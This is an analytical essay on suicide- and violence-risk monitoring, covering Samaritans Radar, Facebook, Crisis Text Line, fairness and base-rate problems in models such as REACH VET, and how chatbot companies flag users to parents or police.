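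The charity's main defense was that the tweets were public and subscribers could have read them anyway. That was true, but it didn't account for how people used Twitter. Responsible Data's *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter* (2016) points out that someone with few followers who tweets in the middle of the night can reasonably expect almost nobody to notice. Radar drew subscribers' attention to such tweets. People could opt out by messaging Samaritans, but only if they had heard of the app, and at first the charity offered this option only to organizations.

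Samaritans also denied that it was legally responsible for the data, and argued that even if it was, exemptions in data protection law probably applied because people's "vital interests" were at stake. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, disagreed about responsibility in a letter that Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015) reproduces, because Samaritans had decided how and why to process the data and had stored flagged tweets and a count of flags for each person. The regulator added that organizations must treat people fairly even when they use public information, and that an email from a respected suicide charity carries far more weight than the original tweet.

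In its letter, the regulator also treated accuracy as part of fairness. Press reports suggested that only 4% of Radar's alerts were genuine, which, as with the school alerts, means that the distress was real, not that a suicide followed. The regulator questioned whether a system with such a low success rate could be fair to the people it flagged. It concluded that the app was "unlikely to be compliant" with the law, although it had received no complaints showing that anyone had suffered damage.

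By then the app was no longer available. Samaritans suspended it after nine days, apologized a week later, closed it permanently in March 2015 and deleted the data.

### Facebook

In 2017, Facebook began testing software to detect suicidal posts, and that November it expanded the software beyond the United States. The software scanned posts, live videos and comments from friends such as "Are you ok?" Trained reviewers looked at what it flagged and could show the user a list of helplines and other support, or ask emergency services to check on the person.

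The company said it had worked with first responders on more than 100 such checks in one month of 2017. In 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in the past year. In its defense, Facebook said that help has to come quickly and that software could bring the most urgent posts to reviewers sooner than users' reports could.

Users could not opt out. Legal scholars objected that Facebook was drawing conclusions about people's mental health without being bound by the privacy rules that apply to doctors, and that its calls could send armed police to someone's door. The psychiatrist John Torous told The New York Times in 2018 that outsiders couldn't tell what the software was picking up or whether the response suited the risk. The figure of 3,500 doesn't resolve his concern, because it doesn't show how many of those people were in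 danger or how many ended up hospitalized, arrested or hurt.

The program continued, but Facebook left the European Union out of the expansion. Observers attributed this to EU data protection law, which gives health information special protection. The law allows an organization to process such information without consent to protect someone's vital interests, but only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. Most people writing a Facebook post are capable of responding to a request for consent, so this exception would not cover them.

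### Crisis Text Line

Crisis Text Line is an American nonprofit whose volunteers counsel people by text message. It uses software to find the texters in greatest danger and move them to the front of the queue. Few people would object to that use of their messages, since they wrote to get help.

In January 2022, Politico reported that the nonprofit had also shared data from these conversations with Loris, a company it had spun off to sell customer service software. The nonprofit replied that it had removed identifying details and that texters had agreed to its terms of service. It also expected a share of Loris's revenue, which would help pay for the counseling. Former volunteers and privacy experts objected, and a member of the Federal Communications Commission asked the nonprofit to stop sharing the data. Within days it ended the arrangement and asked Loris to delete the data.

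Removing names reduces the risk that a stranger will recognize a texter, but it doesn't give an organization permission to use the conversation for another purpose. Someone who is thinking about suicide can't be expected to study terms of service. The nonprofit could have asked people later, when they were safe, whether a company could learn from their messages, and some would probably have agreed.

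### Does a risk to life justify acting without consent?

Doctors operate on an unconscious accident victim without consent because the danger is immediate, the patient can't answer and nearly everyone would want the operation. Supporters of monitoring for suicide risk argue similarly that death is irreversible, that many people are later glad someone intervened, and that losing some privacy is a small harm compared with dying.

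Like the case for coercion, this argument is much stronger for someone who has just announced a plan to die than for someone on a monthly list. Most of REACH VET's flags go to veterans it has flagged before, so VHA has had plenty of time to ask them. The danger is also much less certain, since nearly all the flags are false.

A low PPV matters more for some of the four permissions than for others. It is not a reason to avoid computing scores, because VHA has to score everyone to produce a list, and a score affects a patient little if few people see it. It matters somewhat for a phone call, which most patients say they would accept. It matters most for telling third parties. At REACH VET's PPV of 5.2% for attempts or deaths within a month, a program that alerted families would reveal the psychiatric risk of 18 people who did not have the event for each one who did. A clinician should speak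 to the patient first, and tell others without permission only if that conversation or other direct evidence points to immediate danger.

Letting people opt out of scoring would probably lead to few additional deaths. Suppose that 13% of VHA patients opted out, the share of Yarborough and colleagues' interviewees who opposed the models, and that their risk was average. REACH VET flags about 3.4 of the people who die by suicide each month, so it would miss about 0.4 of them. If outreach prevents 10% of suicides among flagged patients, the opt-outs would lead to about one extra death every two years. The number would be higher if the people who opted out were at higher risk, as those with bad memories of psychiatric care might be, but even at three times the average risk it would be under two deaths a year.

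Requiring people to opt in would exclude far more of them than letting them opt out, because most people don't answer letters. Fewer than one in ten replied to Penfold and colleagues, even though they were offered payment. If only a tenth of veterans opted in, REACH VET would lose about nine-tenths of any benefit it provides. A clear notice and an easy way to opt out respect people who object while still including those who never respond.

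### Do monitored people stop talking?

If people think that an honest answer could bring the police, they may stop answering honestly. This *chilling effect* could leave them in more danger, and it would also make them harder for the model to identify, because it relies partly on diagnoses and questionnaires.

People hold back a great deal when they expect someone to act on their answers, and some of the clearest evidence comes from soldiers. *Importance of Anonymity to Encourage Honest Reporting in Mental Health Screening After Combat Deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) compared an Army unit's answers on the routine health form, which identifies the soldier, with its answers on an anonymous survey. Soldiers reported depression, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts two to four times as often on the anonymous survey. They may have worried about their careers, so the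 difference could be smaller among civilians.

There is less evidence about prediction programs. Twitter users said that Radar would make them censor themselves, but nobody seems to have measured whether they did, and the app lasted only nine days. One HealthPartners patient told Yarborough and colleagues that people might not share all their risk factors for fear of being hospitalized. Young patients in *Exploring the Perspectives of Pediatric Health Care Providers, Youth Patients, and Caregivers* thought that pressing people to discuss their mental health against their wishes could discourage them from seeking care later. One imagined coming in with a twisted ankle and spending the whole visit on depression.

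Some findings suggest that acting on predictions does not damage patients' trust or deter them from care. No patient in the two pilots reported that a conversation about suicide had damaged their relationship with the clinician or case manager, though most didn't know about the model. In McCarthy and colleagues' evaluation, flagged veterans missed slightly fewer appointments, whereas one would expect them to miss more if the calls were scaring them off. But that comparison would not detect a chilling effect if news of the program made unflagged veterans more guarded too.

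Even if outreach prevents 10% of suicides among flagged patients, monitoring could cancel that benefit by raising the suicide rate among all VHA patients by just 0.2%, an increase too small to detect directly.

Keeping risk prediction secret would avoid a chilling effect only until patients found out, and they would then have good reason to distrust what the health system told them. It seems better to tell patients about it and promise that a score alone will never lead to a police visit or a forced hospital stay, which many of them fear. The chilling effect is probably greatest where people write freely because they assume nobody is watching, as Twitter users did and many chatbot users may now.

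Health systems could measure how patients react to notice. In a rollout like Stumbo and colleagues' trial, researchers could randomly choose some clinics to tell every patient about the model, then compare how many patients there and at the other clinics skip the question about suicidal thoughts, answer "not at all" or stop coming to appointments. All three outcomes are common enough for a trial to detect modest changes within months.

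## Fairness between groups in prediction and in response

Suicide risk differs between groups of patients, and which group has the higher risk can depend on whether the outcome is death or an attempt. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* (Shortreed, Walker and colleagues, 2023) covers mental health visits in seven US health systems. Within 90 days, a suicide followed 0.036% of men's visits and 0.015% of women's, while an attempt followed 0.55% of men's visits and 0.71% of women's. A program that aims to prevent deaths will therefore tend to flag men, while one that aims to prevent attempts will flag more women.

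### Why a program can't be equally accurate in every sense

A program might have a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95% in two groups of 100,000 people, one with a base rate of 1% and the other with a base rate of 0.25%. In the higher-risk group, it would make 500 correct flags and 4,950 false ones, a PPV of 9.2%. In the lower-risk group, it would make 125 correct flags and 4,988 false ones, a PPV of 2.4%.

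The program treats the groups equally if the standard is equal error rates, since it misses half of the events in each group and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. But a flag is only about a quarter as likely to be correct in the lower-risk group as in the higher-risk group, so the program treats them unequally if the standard is how often flags are correct.

This conflict follows from the formula for PPV. Groups with the same sensitivity and specificity have the same likelihood ratio, so if their base rates differ, their PPVs must differ, unless the model never flags anyone falsely.

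The program has to move one group's threshold to equalize the PPVs. The table shows what the downsides would be, assuming that scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| Rule | Higher-risk group: sensitivity | False flags | PPV | Lower-risk group: sensitivity | False flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sensitivity and specificity | 50% | 4,950 | 9.2% | 50% | 4,988 | 2.4% |
| Same PPV, by flagging fewer people in the lower-risk group | 50% | 4,950 | 9.2% | 15% | 380 | 9.2% |
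| Same PPV, by flagging more people in the higher-risk group | 90% | 36,000 | 2.4% | 50% | 4,988 | 2.4% |
| Same risk cutoff (3.8%) | 50% | 4,950 | 9.2% | 20% | 630 | 7.3% |

If the program raised the lower-risk group's threshold, it would miss another 87 of that group's 250 events. Lowering the higher-risk group's threshold would let it find about 400 more events, but it would have to flag more than a third of that group.

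The last rule responds to everyone whose predicted risk is above 3.8%, whichever group they belong to. Sensitivity and PPV both differ between the groups under this rule, because fewer people in the lower-risk group reach the cutoff. It is the best starting point if the response helps and harms both groups equally, because it follows from the break-even rule and gives the same help to people at the same risk.

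But a common cutoff is fair only if the predictions are equally well calibrated in each group. If a model underestimates one group's risk, some people in that group will not get calls that others in the same danger receive.

### Models that miss some groups' suicides

In 2021, Yates Coley and colleagues tested how well two models predicted suicide within 90 days of a mental health visit across racial and ethnic groups. They used data from nearly 14 million visits by 1.4 million patients in seven health systems between 2009 and 2017. They trained a penalized regression and a random forest on half the patients and tested them on the other half. The inputs included race, ethnicity, diagnoses, prescriptions, past suicide attempts and questionnaire answers. The AUCs below appear in Psychiatric News' *Suicide Prediction Models May Lead to Greater Racial Health Disparities* (2021).

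| Patients' recorded race or ethnicity | Visits followed by suicide | Rate per 10,000 visits | AUC, regression | AUC, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,134 | 2.65 | 0.828 | 0.812 |
| Hispanic | 392 | 1.18 | 0.855 | 0.831 |
| Asian | 187 | 2.99 | 0.834 | 0.882 |
| Black | 65 | 0.56 | 0.775 | 0.786 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 21 | 2.18 | 0.599 | 0.642 |
| Not recorded | 313 | 5.71 | 0.640 | 0.676 |

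When one of the models flagged the 5% of visits with the highest predicted risk, it identified nearly half of the suicides among white patients but only about 7% of those among Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients, according to Kaiser Permanente's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021).

The reasons seem to differ between these groups. The models ranked Black patients fairly well against one another. With an AUC of 0.775, a model that flagged the top 10% of Black patients' visits would typically find about 40% of their suicides. But with a single cutoff that flagged the top 10% of all patients' visits, the regression found only 10% of Black patients' suicides (95% confidence interval 0% to 23%), compared with 62% for white patients. Much of the gap probably arises because few Black patients reach a common cutoff, as in the last row of the earlier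 table.

A separate, lower cutoff for Black patients would flag more of those who later die by suicide. But it could also expose people at low risk to intrusive interventions, as NEI's *Suicide Risk Prediction Tools Fail Certain Populations, Including People of Color* points out. This drawback matters much less if the intervention is a phone call than if it is a forced hospital stay.

A different cutoff would do little to help American Indian and Alaska Native patients. Their recorded suicide rate was close to that of white patients, but the regression ranked them by risk only slightly better than chance.

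Coley and colleagues suggest several causes, the simplest being that the models had too few deaths to learn from. The 3,143 visits followed by suicide were made by only 768 people, about four visits each, so the 21 visits by American Indian and Alaska Native patients may represent only about five people. Small numbers can't be the whole explanation, because the models ranked patients with no recorded race far less accurately than Asian patients, who had fewer visits followed by suicide.

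Unequal access to care could explain more. Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients face more barriers to mental health treatment, and clinicians are less likely to diagnose those who get treatment. A model built on diagnoses and prescriptions will give a low score to someone whose depression nobody has recorded. Patients with no recorded race may also have had little contact with the health system, or little trust in it.

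The death records may also be wrong, because officials sometimes classify a suicide as an accident or a death of undetermined intent. The review *Application of Natural Language Processing (NLP) in Detecting and Preventing Suicide Ideation* describes a study of written accounts of deaths in 37 states, in which software identified suicides among Black people considerably better when researchers built its models on race-specific accounts.

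If officials misclassified half of the suicides in one group, a model trained on their records would underestimate that group's risk by half and flag too few of its members. Testing the model against the same records would not reveal the missing deaths, because sensitivity is calculated only from deaths that officials recorded as suicides.

Models that predict attempts perform more evenly across groups than models that predict deaths. Kaiser Permanente audited the attempt model its Washington clinics were using and found no racial or ethnic disparities in performance. Attempts are nearly 30 times as common as deaths in these data, and their rates vary less between groups. In Shortreed and colleagues' data, an attempt followed 0.52% of Black patients' mental health visits, 0.71% of white patients' and 0.80% of American Indian and Alaska Native patients'.

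The Mental Health Research Network's suicide-attempt model for primary care also worked well in a mostly American Indian population, with an AUC of 0.81. American Indian patients had made only about 1% of the visits in the model's original test data, according to *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*. A model trained on local records did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.83.

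In *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification*, Goklish, Haroz and colleagues (2026) applied the local model to 26,896 emergency department visits at an Indian Health Service facility. The roughly 5% of visits that the model ranked highest included 43% of the visits followed by an attempt or death within 90 days. A four-question screening tool identified 18%. Both percentages are imprecise because only 102 visits had that outcome. Still, health records can help identify American Indian patients at risk.

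These results depend on recorded attempts. If people in one group are less likely to reach a hospital after an attempt, the audit will leave out many of the people the model missed. Small health systems may also have too few recorded attempts to audit at all. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* (Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 755,322 visits at UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts. Some models found none of the attempts by Black patients. But at the average attempt rate, the test data would have contained only about 15 visits linked to such attempts, too few to tell whether those models were worse for Black patients or missed the attempts by chance.

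More elaborate methods are unlikely to close these gaps. Coley's team expected the random forest to be more accurate across racial groups, but it wasn't. Shortreed and colleagues found that a combination of models using about 1,500 predictors had an AUC at most 0.02 higher than a regression using about 100. The results were similar across groups defined by race, ethnicity and sex.

### Women veterans and REACH VET's inputs

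The public argument about fairness in REACH VET has mostly been about the model's inputs. In March 2024 the nonprofit Disabled American Veterans objected that the model left out military sexual trauma (sexual assault or harassment during military service). About one in three women and one in 50 men tell their VA provider that they have experienced it. The organization asked VA to add this trauma and intimate partner violence to the model.

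That May, an investigation by The Fuller Project, a nonprofit newsroom, drew wider attention to the issue. The Markup's *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024) reports its findings. The model raised the scores of divorced or widowed men but had no similar input for any group of women. Being a white man also raised the score. The suicide rate among women veterans rose 24% between 2020 and 2021, about four times the increase among men.

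Matthew Miller, VA's head of suicide prevention, replied that developers had considered military sexual trauma along with hundreds of other variables, but that it was not among the most powerful predictors. Naomi Mathis of Disabled American Veterans answered that many survivors never report the trauma, so its apparent lack of statistical importance proves little. Government Executive's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* cites a VA official who said the model prioritizes people at the highest risk, not men.

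Miller could be right about the statistics, and his critics could still be right to object. Women are roughly a tenth of VHA's patients and have a lower suicide rate than men, so men account for the great majority of the deaths used to train the model. A predictor that matters mainly for women would barely improve the model's overall accuracy, even if it doubled women's risk. VHA's fitting method drops weak predictors, so it could easily drop such a predictor.

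But a missing input doesn't show that REACH VET misses women. In McCarthy and colleagues' evaluation, women made up 6% to 7% of patients in the top tier. If the differences between men and women in Shortreed and colleagues' civilian patients also hold for veterans, women account for about 4% of VHA's suicides and 11% of its attempts. On that rough estimate, women's share of flagged patients is higher than their share of suicides but much lower than their share of attempts. The best evidence that REACH VET helps anyone concerns attempts, so the lower share is a reason to think the program underserves women, whatever inputs its model uses.

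In September 2024 Senator Jon Tester, who chaired the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee, introduced a bill that would have required VA to include "risk factors weighted for women". VA was already revising the model and said it was considering pregnancy, endometriosis and other conditions as well as the two disputed inputs. Version 2.0 added those two inputs in June 2025 and removed race and ethnicity. A later funding law encouraged VA to keep using predictive models and provided $698 million for suicide prevention as a whole, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk*.

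Oak Ridge National Laboratory reports "equitable performance across demographic groups" in its summary of the new model but gives no figures for any group. VA could settle much of the argument by publishing sensitivity and PPV for women and men. It would have to use attempts, because too few women die by suicide to measure these reliably from deaths. By the same rough estimate, about seven women in VHA care die by suicide in a month, so a model that finds 2% of suicides would flag one of them about every seven months.

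### Do group-specific inputs help?

Veterans who have recently been in jail, in prison or before a court are a test case for whether adding inputs for a group makes a model work better for that group. Their suicide rate in 2018 was more than twice the VHA average, yet the 2017 model had no input for legal involvement.

The model still flagged these patients more often than others. Harris and colleagues report that they made up 0.8% of VHA's patients but 11.8% of those flagged. Each month the model flagged 1.5% of them, about 17 times the share of other patients it flagged. It missed 82% of their suicides, compared with 98% among all patients, but the 82% is based on only about 17 deaths over five months and has an interval from 57% to 97%. It missed 72% of their suicide attempts and deaths combined, compared with 86% among all patients.

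Meerwijk and colleagues found that adding a simple marker for legal involvement didn't change the model's predictive ability. The other inputs evidently capture much of the same information, since veterans with legal involvement often have psychiatric stays, addictions and past suicide attempts in their records. The researchers then tried four inputs that clinicians had suggested for this group: family discord, severe pain, a positive answer on a suicide questionnaire, and past attempts that caused injury.

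| Model, tested on veterans with legal involvement in 2021 | PPV for attempts or deaths | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all VHA patients | 11.7% | 55.1% |
| Trained only on veterans with legal involvement | 12.4% | 52.7% |
| The same, with four added inputs | 12.1% | 53.6% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Meerwijk and colleagues trained all three models to predict attempts as well as deaths, and this change of outcome seems to have made a larger difference. Even the general model missed 55% of this group's events, compared with 72% for the original model in 2018. The comparison favors the newer models, because the researchers tested them on the data used to build them and defined legal involvement somewhat more broadly.

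This is a reason not to expect much from the two inputs added in version 2.0. Many women who report military sexual trauma also have diagnoses of depression or post-traumatic stress in their records, which may already raise their scores. The new input also can't help women who have never told VA about the trauma. But the two groups differ, because the old model already gave many veterans with legal involvement high scores, while women were underrepresented in the top tier. Training the next version on suicide attempts might help women more than any single input.

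### What removing race can cost

If the model uses race, two veterans with otherwise identical records could get different scores, and the white veteran might get a call that the Black veteran doesn't. Many people reasonably find that objectionable. Removing race gives the two veterans the same score, but it can make the predictions less accurate for the smaller group.

In Coley and colleagues' data, the recorded suicide rate after a visit was 2.65 per 10,000 for white patients and 0.56 for Black patients, and white patients made seven times as many visits. If the rates differed by that much even among patients with identical records, a model that did not use race would give both groups a risk of about 2.4 per 10,000. That is about 10% below the recorded rate for white patients but more than four times the rate for Black patients.

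This error might do Black patients more good than harm in a program that offers a phone call. They would get more unnecessary calls, but the model would also flag more of those in danger. If officials have misclassified many Black patients' suicides, the higher estimate may also be closer to the truth. The same error would be harmful if a flag led to coercion.

Removing race has the opposite effect on a group whose records understate its risk. *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models* discusses a model that selects people for lung cancer screening. When researchers removed race, the model selected fewer of the African Americans who went on to develop lung cancer and more of the Hispanic Americans who did, with little change for white people. If American Indian veterans face extra risk that their diagnoses don't reflect, version 2.0 will rank them too low.

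Keeping race in the model also causes a problem, because differences in suicide rates between groups change over time. Developers fitted the 2017 model to deaths from fiscal years 2009 to 2011. Bommersbach, Rosenheck and Rhee (2023), in *Racial and ethnic differences in suicidal behavior and mental health service use*, note that US suicide rates have since fallen among white people and risen among Black and Hispanic people. A model that kept adding the same amount to white patients' risk scores would gradually direct more calls to the wrong patients.

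Removing race was a defensible choice for a program whose main response is a call, provided VA still checks the results by race. Version 2.0 includes information about the areas where veterans live, which may partly stand in for race, so VA can't assume that the model's predictions no longer depend on race.

### When the same flag brings different responses

Equal accuracy across groups doesn't make a program fair if the response to a flag differs. For example, flagged patients in two groups might have the same 5% risk of a suicide attempt, but clinicians phone those in the first group and write safety plans with them, while police take those in the second group to a locked ward.

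If flagged patients in one group receive calls and those in another are hospitalized, an audit of the model would not detect the difference. At the earlier figure of $130,000 lost per attempt, calls that prevent 17% of attempts are worth about $1,100 per flagged patient and cost $172. A hospital stay that prevents half of attempts is worth $3,250 but costs $20,000 in money and harm. Each flag therefore produces a net gain of about $930 in the first group and a net loss of nearly $17,000 in the second.

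Differences in how groups are treated after being flagged can arise unintentionally. Under REACH VET, a veteran already in mental health treatment gets the call from their own clinician, while others may hear from a stranger, so a group with less access to treatment will get more calls from strangers. Veterans with legal involvement are flagged unusually often, and a police visit could have worse consequences for someone on parole than for other patients.

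Some evidence of unequal care comes from a survey of veterans who served after September 11, 2001, reported in *Mental health care may not keep pace with needs of women veterans* (Schoenherr, 2026). Women described substantially more mental health and substance use problems than men, but their mental health appointments did not increase. The survey didn't follow patients whom a model had flagged, so it shows only that greater need doesn't always lead to more care.

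The response also depends on where a veteran lives. Suicide prevention coordinators told Government Executive that support from their supervisors varied between facilities, and some have much larger caseloads than others. Suppose a model flags the patients who account for 44% of attempts everywhere, and outreach prevents 17% of attempts among the patients staff reach. A facility that reaches 88% of flagged patients would prevent 6.6% of all attempts, and one that reaches 61% would prevent 4.6%. If the understaffed facilities serve more patients from one group, that group gets less protection even if the model is equally accurate for every group.

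Evidence on whether police respond more often to flags for one group than for another is much harder to find. Researchers would need to record who got a call, who got a police visit and who was hospitalized against their will, then compare these outcomes across groups among people with similar scores and similar direct evidence of danger. A count of police visits by race wouldn't be enough, because the groups might differ in how often someone is in immediate danger.

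Unequal responses can also mislead someone auditing the model. Suppose flagged patients in two groups would have the same 10% risk of a suicide attempt without treatment, but staff prevent half of the attempts in one group and none in the other. The observed PPVs would then be 5% and 10%. An auditor who tried to equalize them would raise the threshold for the first group, taking help away from patients who benefit from it, when the problem is that the second group isn't getting effective help.

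Programs should therefore publish clinicians' response to flags by group, as well as the accuracy of the flags. Measuring the response takes far less data than studying deaths. If women are 6.5% of the roughly 6,600 veterans flagged each month, one month's list includes about 430 women, enough to detect a gap of ten percentage points between women and men in the share clinicians reach. VA already tracks flagged patients and their outcomes on a monthly dashboard, but a spokesperson told The Fuller Project that the agency would release the data only in response to a formal records request.

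## When chatbot companies flag users as suicidal or violent

OpenAI claims that ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*. The company uses software to scan conversations for signs of suicide and violence, and its staff can tell a parent, a friend or the police what the software finds. Health systems use models to estimate risk from diagnoses and hospital stays. A chatbot company has more direct evidence because it can read what people write, which sometimes includes a plan. But it usually knows little else about the person and rarely learns what happens to them afterward.

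### From conversation to response

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives the fullest account of the process. Classifiers (models that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and other tools flag conversations and accounts for possible violence. Trained reviewers then read the flagged material together with the user's earlier activity. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case for a deeper investigation, which uses "structured criteria" that OpenAI hasn't published. If the conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the company notifies the police.

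| Response | Main trigger | Does a person review it first? | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help message in the chat | Signs of distress | No | How often it appears, and whether people seek help |
| Notice to a parent | Serious self-harm concern, disordered eating, or a ban for violence | Yes for the first two; the process for violence may differ | Number sent, and how many were mistaken |
| Notice to a trusted contact | Serious self-harm concern | Yes | Number of users enrolled and notices sent |
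| Ended chat or paused account | Fixation on violence | Apparently not | Number of each |
| Ban | Violation of the rules on violence | Usually | Number of bans, and how many appeals succeed |
| Police referral | Imminent and credible risk to others | Yes | Criteria, countries and outcomes |

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults choose one person for the company to notify in a crisis. That person must first accept the role. If the software later detects a serious self-harm concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Reviewers then decide whether to send a notice, which OpenAI aims to do within an hour. The contact learns that self-harm came up but doesn't see any of the chat. Users have much more control here than in most of the health programs, because they agree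 in advance, choose the recipient and get a warning.

Parents receive notices only if their account is linked to their teenager's, and either of them can unlink the accounts. The notices don't include the chat, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. In July 2026 the company added notices about bans for violence, and it is now adding notices about ended chats and paused accounts. It expects some false alarms. When it launched parental controls, it wrote that it was "better to act and alert a parent" than to stay silent (OpenAI's *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish edition of the announcement).

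OpenAI has treated suicide differently from violence when deciding whether to call the police. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes the company as saying that it was not referring self-harm cases to police, to respect users' privacy. In the 2025 announcement, the company said it was working out when to contact emergency services if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and it couldn't reach a parent. The 2026 account of the process mentions police only for harm to others, so it is unclear what OpenAI would do now for a teenager in that situation.

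Less is public about Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, notes that the company's policies set out what it may do, but not who decides, how quickly or by what threshold. He describes two police referrals that became public.

On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a user told Claude that he had bought a rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic banned him and notified San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. He said he had been joking, and by early September police had not arrested him. Six weeks after his messages, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office. The next night she said she had a new gun. Software flagged her messages, reviewers read them, and Anthropic told the police, who arrested her. She faces a felony charge and, according to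 the sheriff, said she used Claude as a diary.

Both reports seem reasonable given what the users wrote. But if Anthropic thought the first threat was imminent, more than three days was a long time to wait. Brinsa doesn't say when the company's software flagged the message or when anyone first read it, so the delay could have come at any step.

### A million false flags

Suppose 1,000 of a billion users will carry out a violent attack in the next year, though nobody knows the real number. Suppose also that a monitor has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 99.9%, far better than any suicide model.

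| | Will attack | Won't attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 990 | 999,999 | 1,000,989 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 998,999,001 | 998,999,011 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

Only about one in 1,000 of this monitor's flags is correct (a PPV of 0.1%), even though its likelihood ratio is 990, about 50 times REACH VET's for suicide deaths.

Human review can remove most of the false flags. At five minutes each, a million flags would take about 40 full-time reviewers a year to read, which a large company can afford. But the reviewers would have to be extremely accurate for most of their referrals to be correct. If they passed on 90% of the attackers and only 1% of everyone else, the police would get 891 correct referrals and 10,000 false ones. Even 1% is optimistic, because reviewers would see only cases that looked enough like threats for a very good monitor to flag them.

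Suicidal distress is far more common. In 2025 OpenAI disclosed that 0.15% of its weekly users expressed a risk of self-harm or suicide and 0.07% showed signs of psychosis or mania, according to *ChatGPT Adds ‘Trusted Contact’ Feature to Send Alerts When Conversations Get Dangerous*. Among a billion weekly users, those rates would amount to 1.5 million and 700,000 people. A suicide-risk monitor with the same sensitivity and specificity as the one in the table would correctly flag about 1.5 million people and wrongly flag about a million. Its PPV would be 60%, 600 times that of the monitor in the table.

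However, this monitor has an easier task, because it only has to recognize distress that a user has already expressed, while the other has to predict what someone will do. Predicting deaths by suicide would be much harder. At a yearly suicide rate of 0.01%, the figure Spittal and colleagues use for the general population, about 1,900 of a billion users would die by suicide in a given week. Even if all of them had told ChatGPT about their distress that week, they would make up only one in 780 of the users who did.

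That is a good reason to show all 1.5 million people a helpline number, but not to send police to any of them without better evidence. The first response has to be automatic because reading 1.5 million conversations a week, at five minutes each, would take more than 3,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI's pages describe human review of self-harm conversations only for users who have a parent or trusted contact to notify.

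### Do the alerts reach parents?

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, tested the parental alerts in 2026. After OpenAI launched its teen version in August, testers sent 450 prompts from an account registered to a 13-year-old and linked to a parent. Child psychiatrists had judged beforehand that 251 of the prompts called for directing the user to crisis help. The parent account received two alerts, one about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating. Before the launch, testers had sent 990 prompts from another account, 541 of which called for crisis help. Those prompts also produced two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it.

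The alerts' sensitivity should be measured per danger rather than per prompt, because a parent needs to know that a child is in danger but doesn't need an alert for each of the 251 serious prompts. Counted per prompt, two alerts would be a sensitivity below 1%, but according to the later account, OpenAI sent an alert about each of the two dangers within an hour of testing on that topic. But OpenAI didn't include in the alerts when the conversation had taken place, and it never repeated them, although the testers kept raising the same subjects.

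In a second, more worrying test, the testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent and played teenagers in crisis for between five minutes and an hour. They explicitly mentioned suicide, self-harm or disordered eating from the first few messages, but no parent account received an alert.

OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. A representative quoted in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) said the company uses this time to check that it isn't connecting a teenager to the wrong adult. Once the accounts are linked, the company has committed to sending alerts within an hour. Common Sense Media stood by its findings and said some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours.

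It didn't say how many. Even if there were only six, getting no alerts would make it unlikely that the true alert rate for such conversations was above about 40%. A 40% rate would be poor for a feature that parents may rely on.

Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend on weeks of account history rather than on how serious a message is. This could be true, but the accounts that produced alerts were also paid and had been linked for much longer than the new accounts, which were free.

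Other tests of ChatGPT's parental alerts also found gaps. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) received alerts for some conversations about physical harm but none for fraud, hate speech, malware or privacy violations. OpenAI doesn't promise alerts on those four topics, so their absence shows the limits of the feature rather than a failure to detect danger. In November the Center for Countering Digital Harm reported that ChatGPT almost never notified parents when a simulated child was in crisis, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026).

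All of these tests checked for missing alerts, and none measured how often parents get alerts about a song lyric or a school essay, so they can't show whether OpenAI should lower its threshold. More alerts would not always help, even for teenagers in real distress. One of Common Sense Media's characters is a 14-year-old girl who lives with an abusive father. Alerting the father could have put a real girl in more danger, but the test counts the missing alert as a failure.

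### Tumbler Ridge

Police allege that in February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, before killing herself (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026).

OpenAI had banned her the previous June. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that automated software had detected her account. Reviewers had considered telling the police but decided not to because they did not find "credible and imminent planning".

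According to The Next Web (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, about a dozen OpenAI employees read the conversations, which described scenarios involving gun violence. Some saw an imminent risk and recommended contacting the police, but the company's leaders decided that the case didn't meet their threshold. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the shooting, as the force confirmed in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026).

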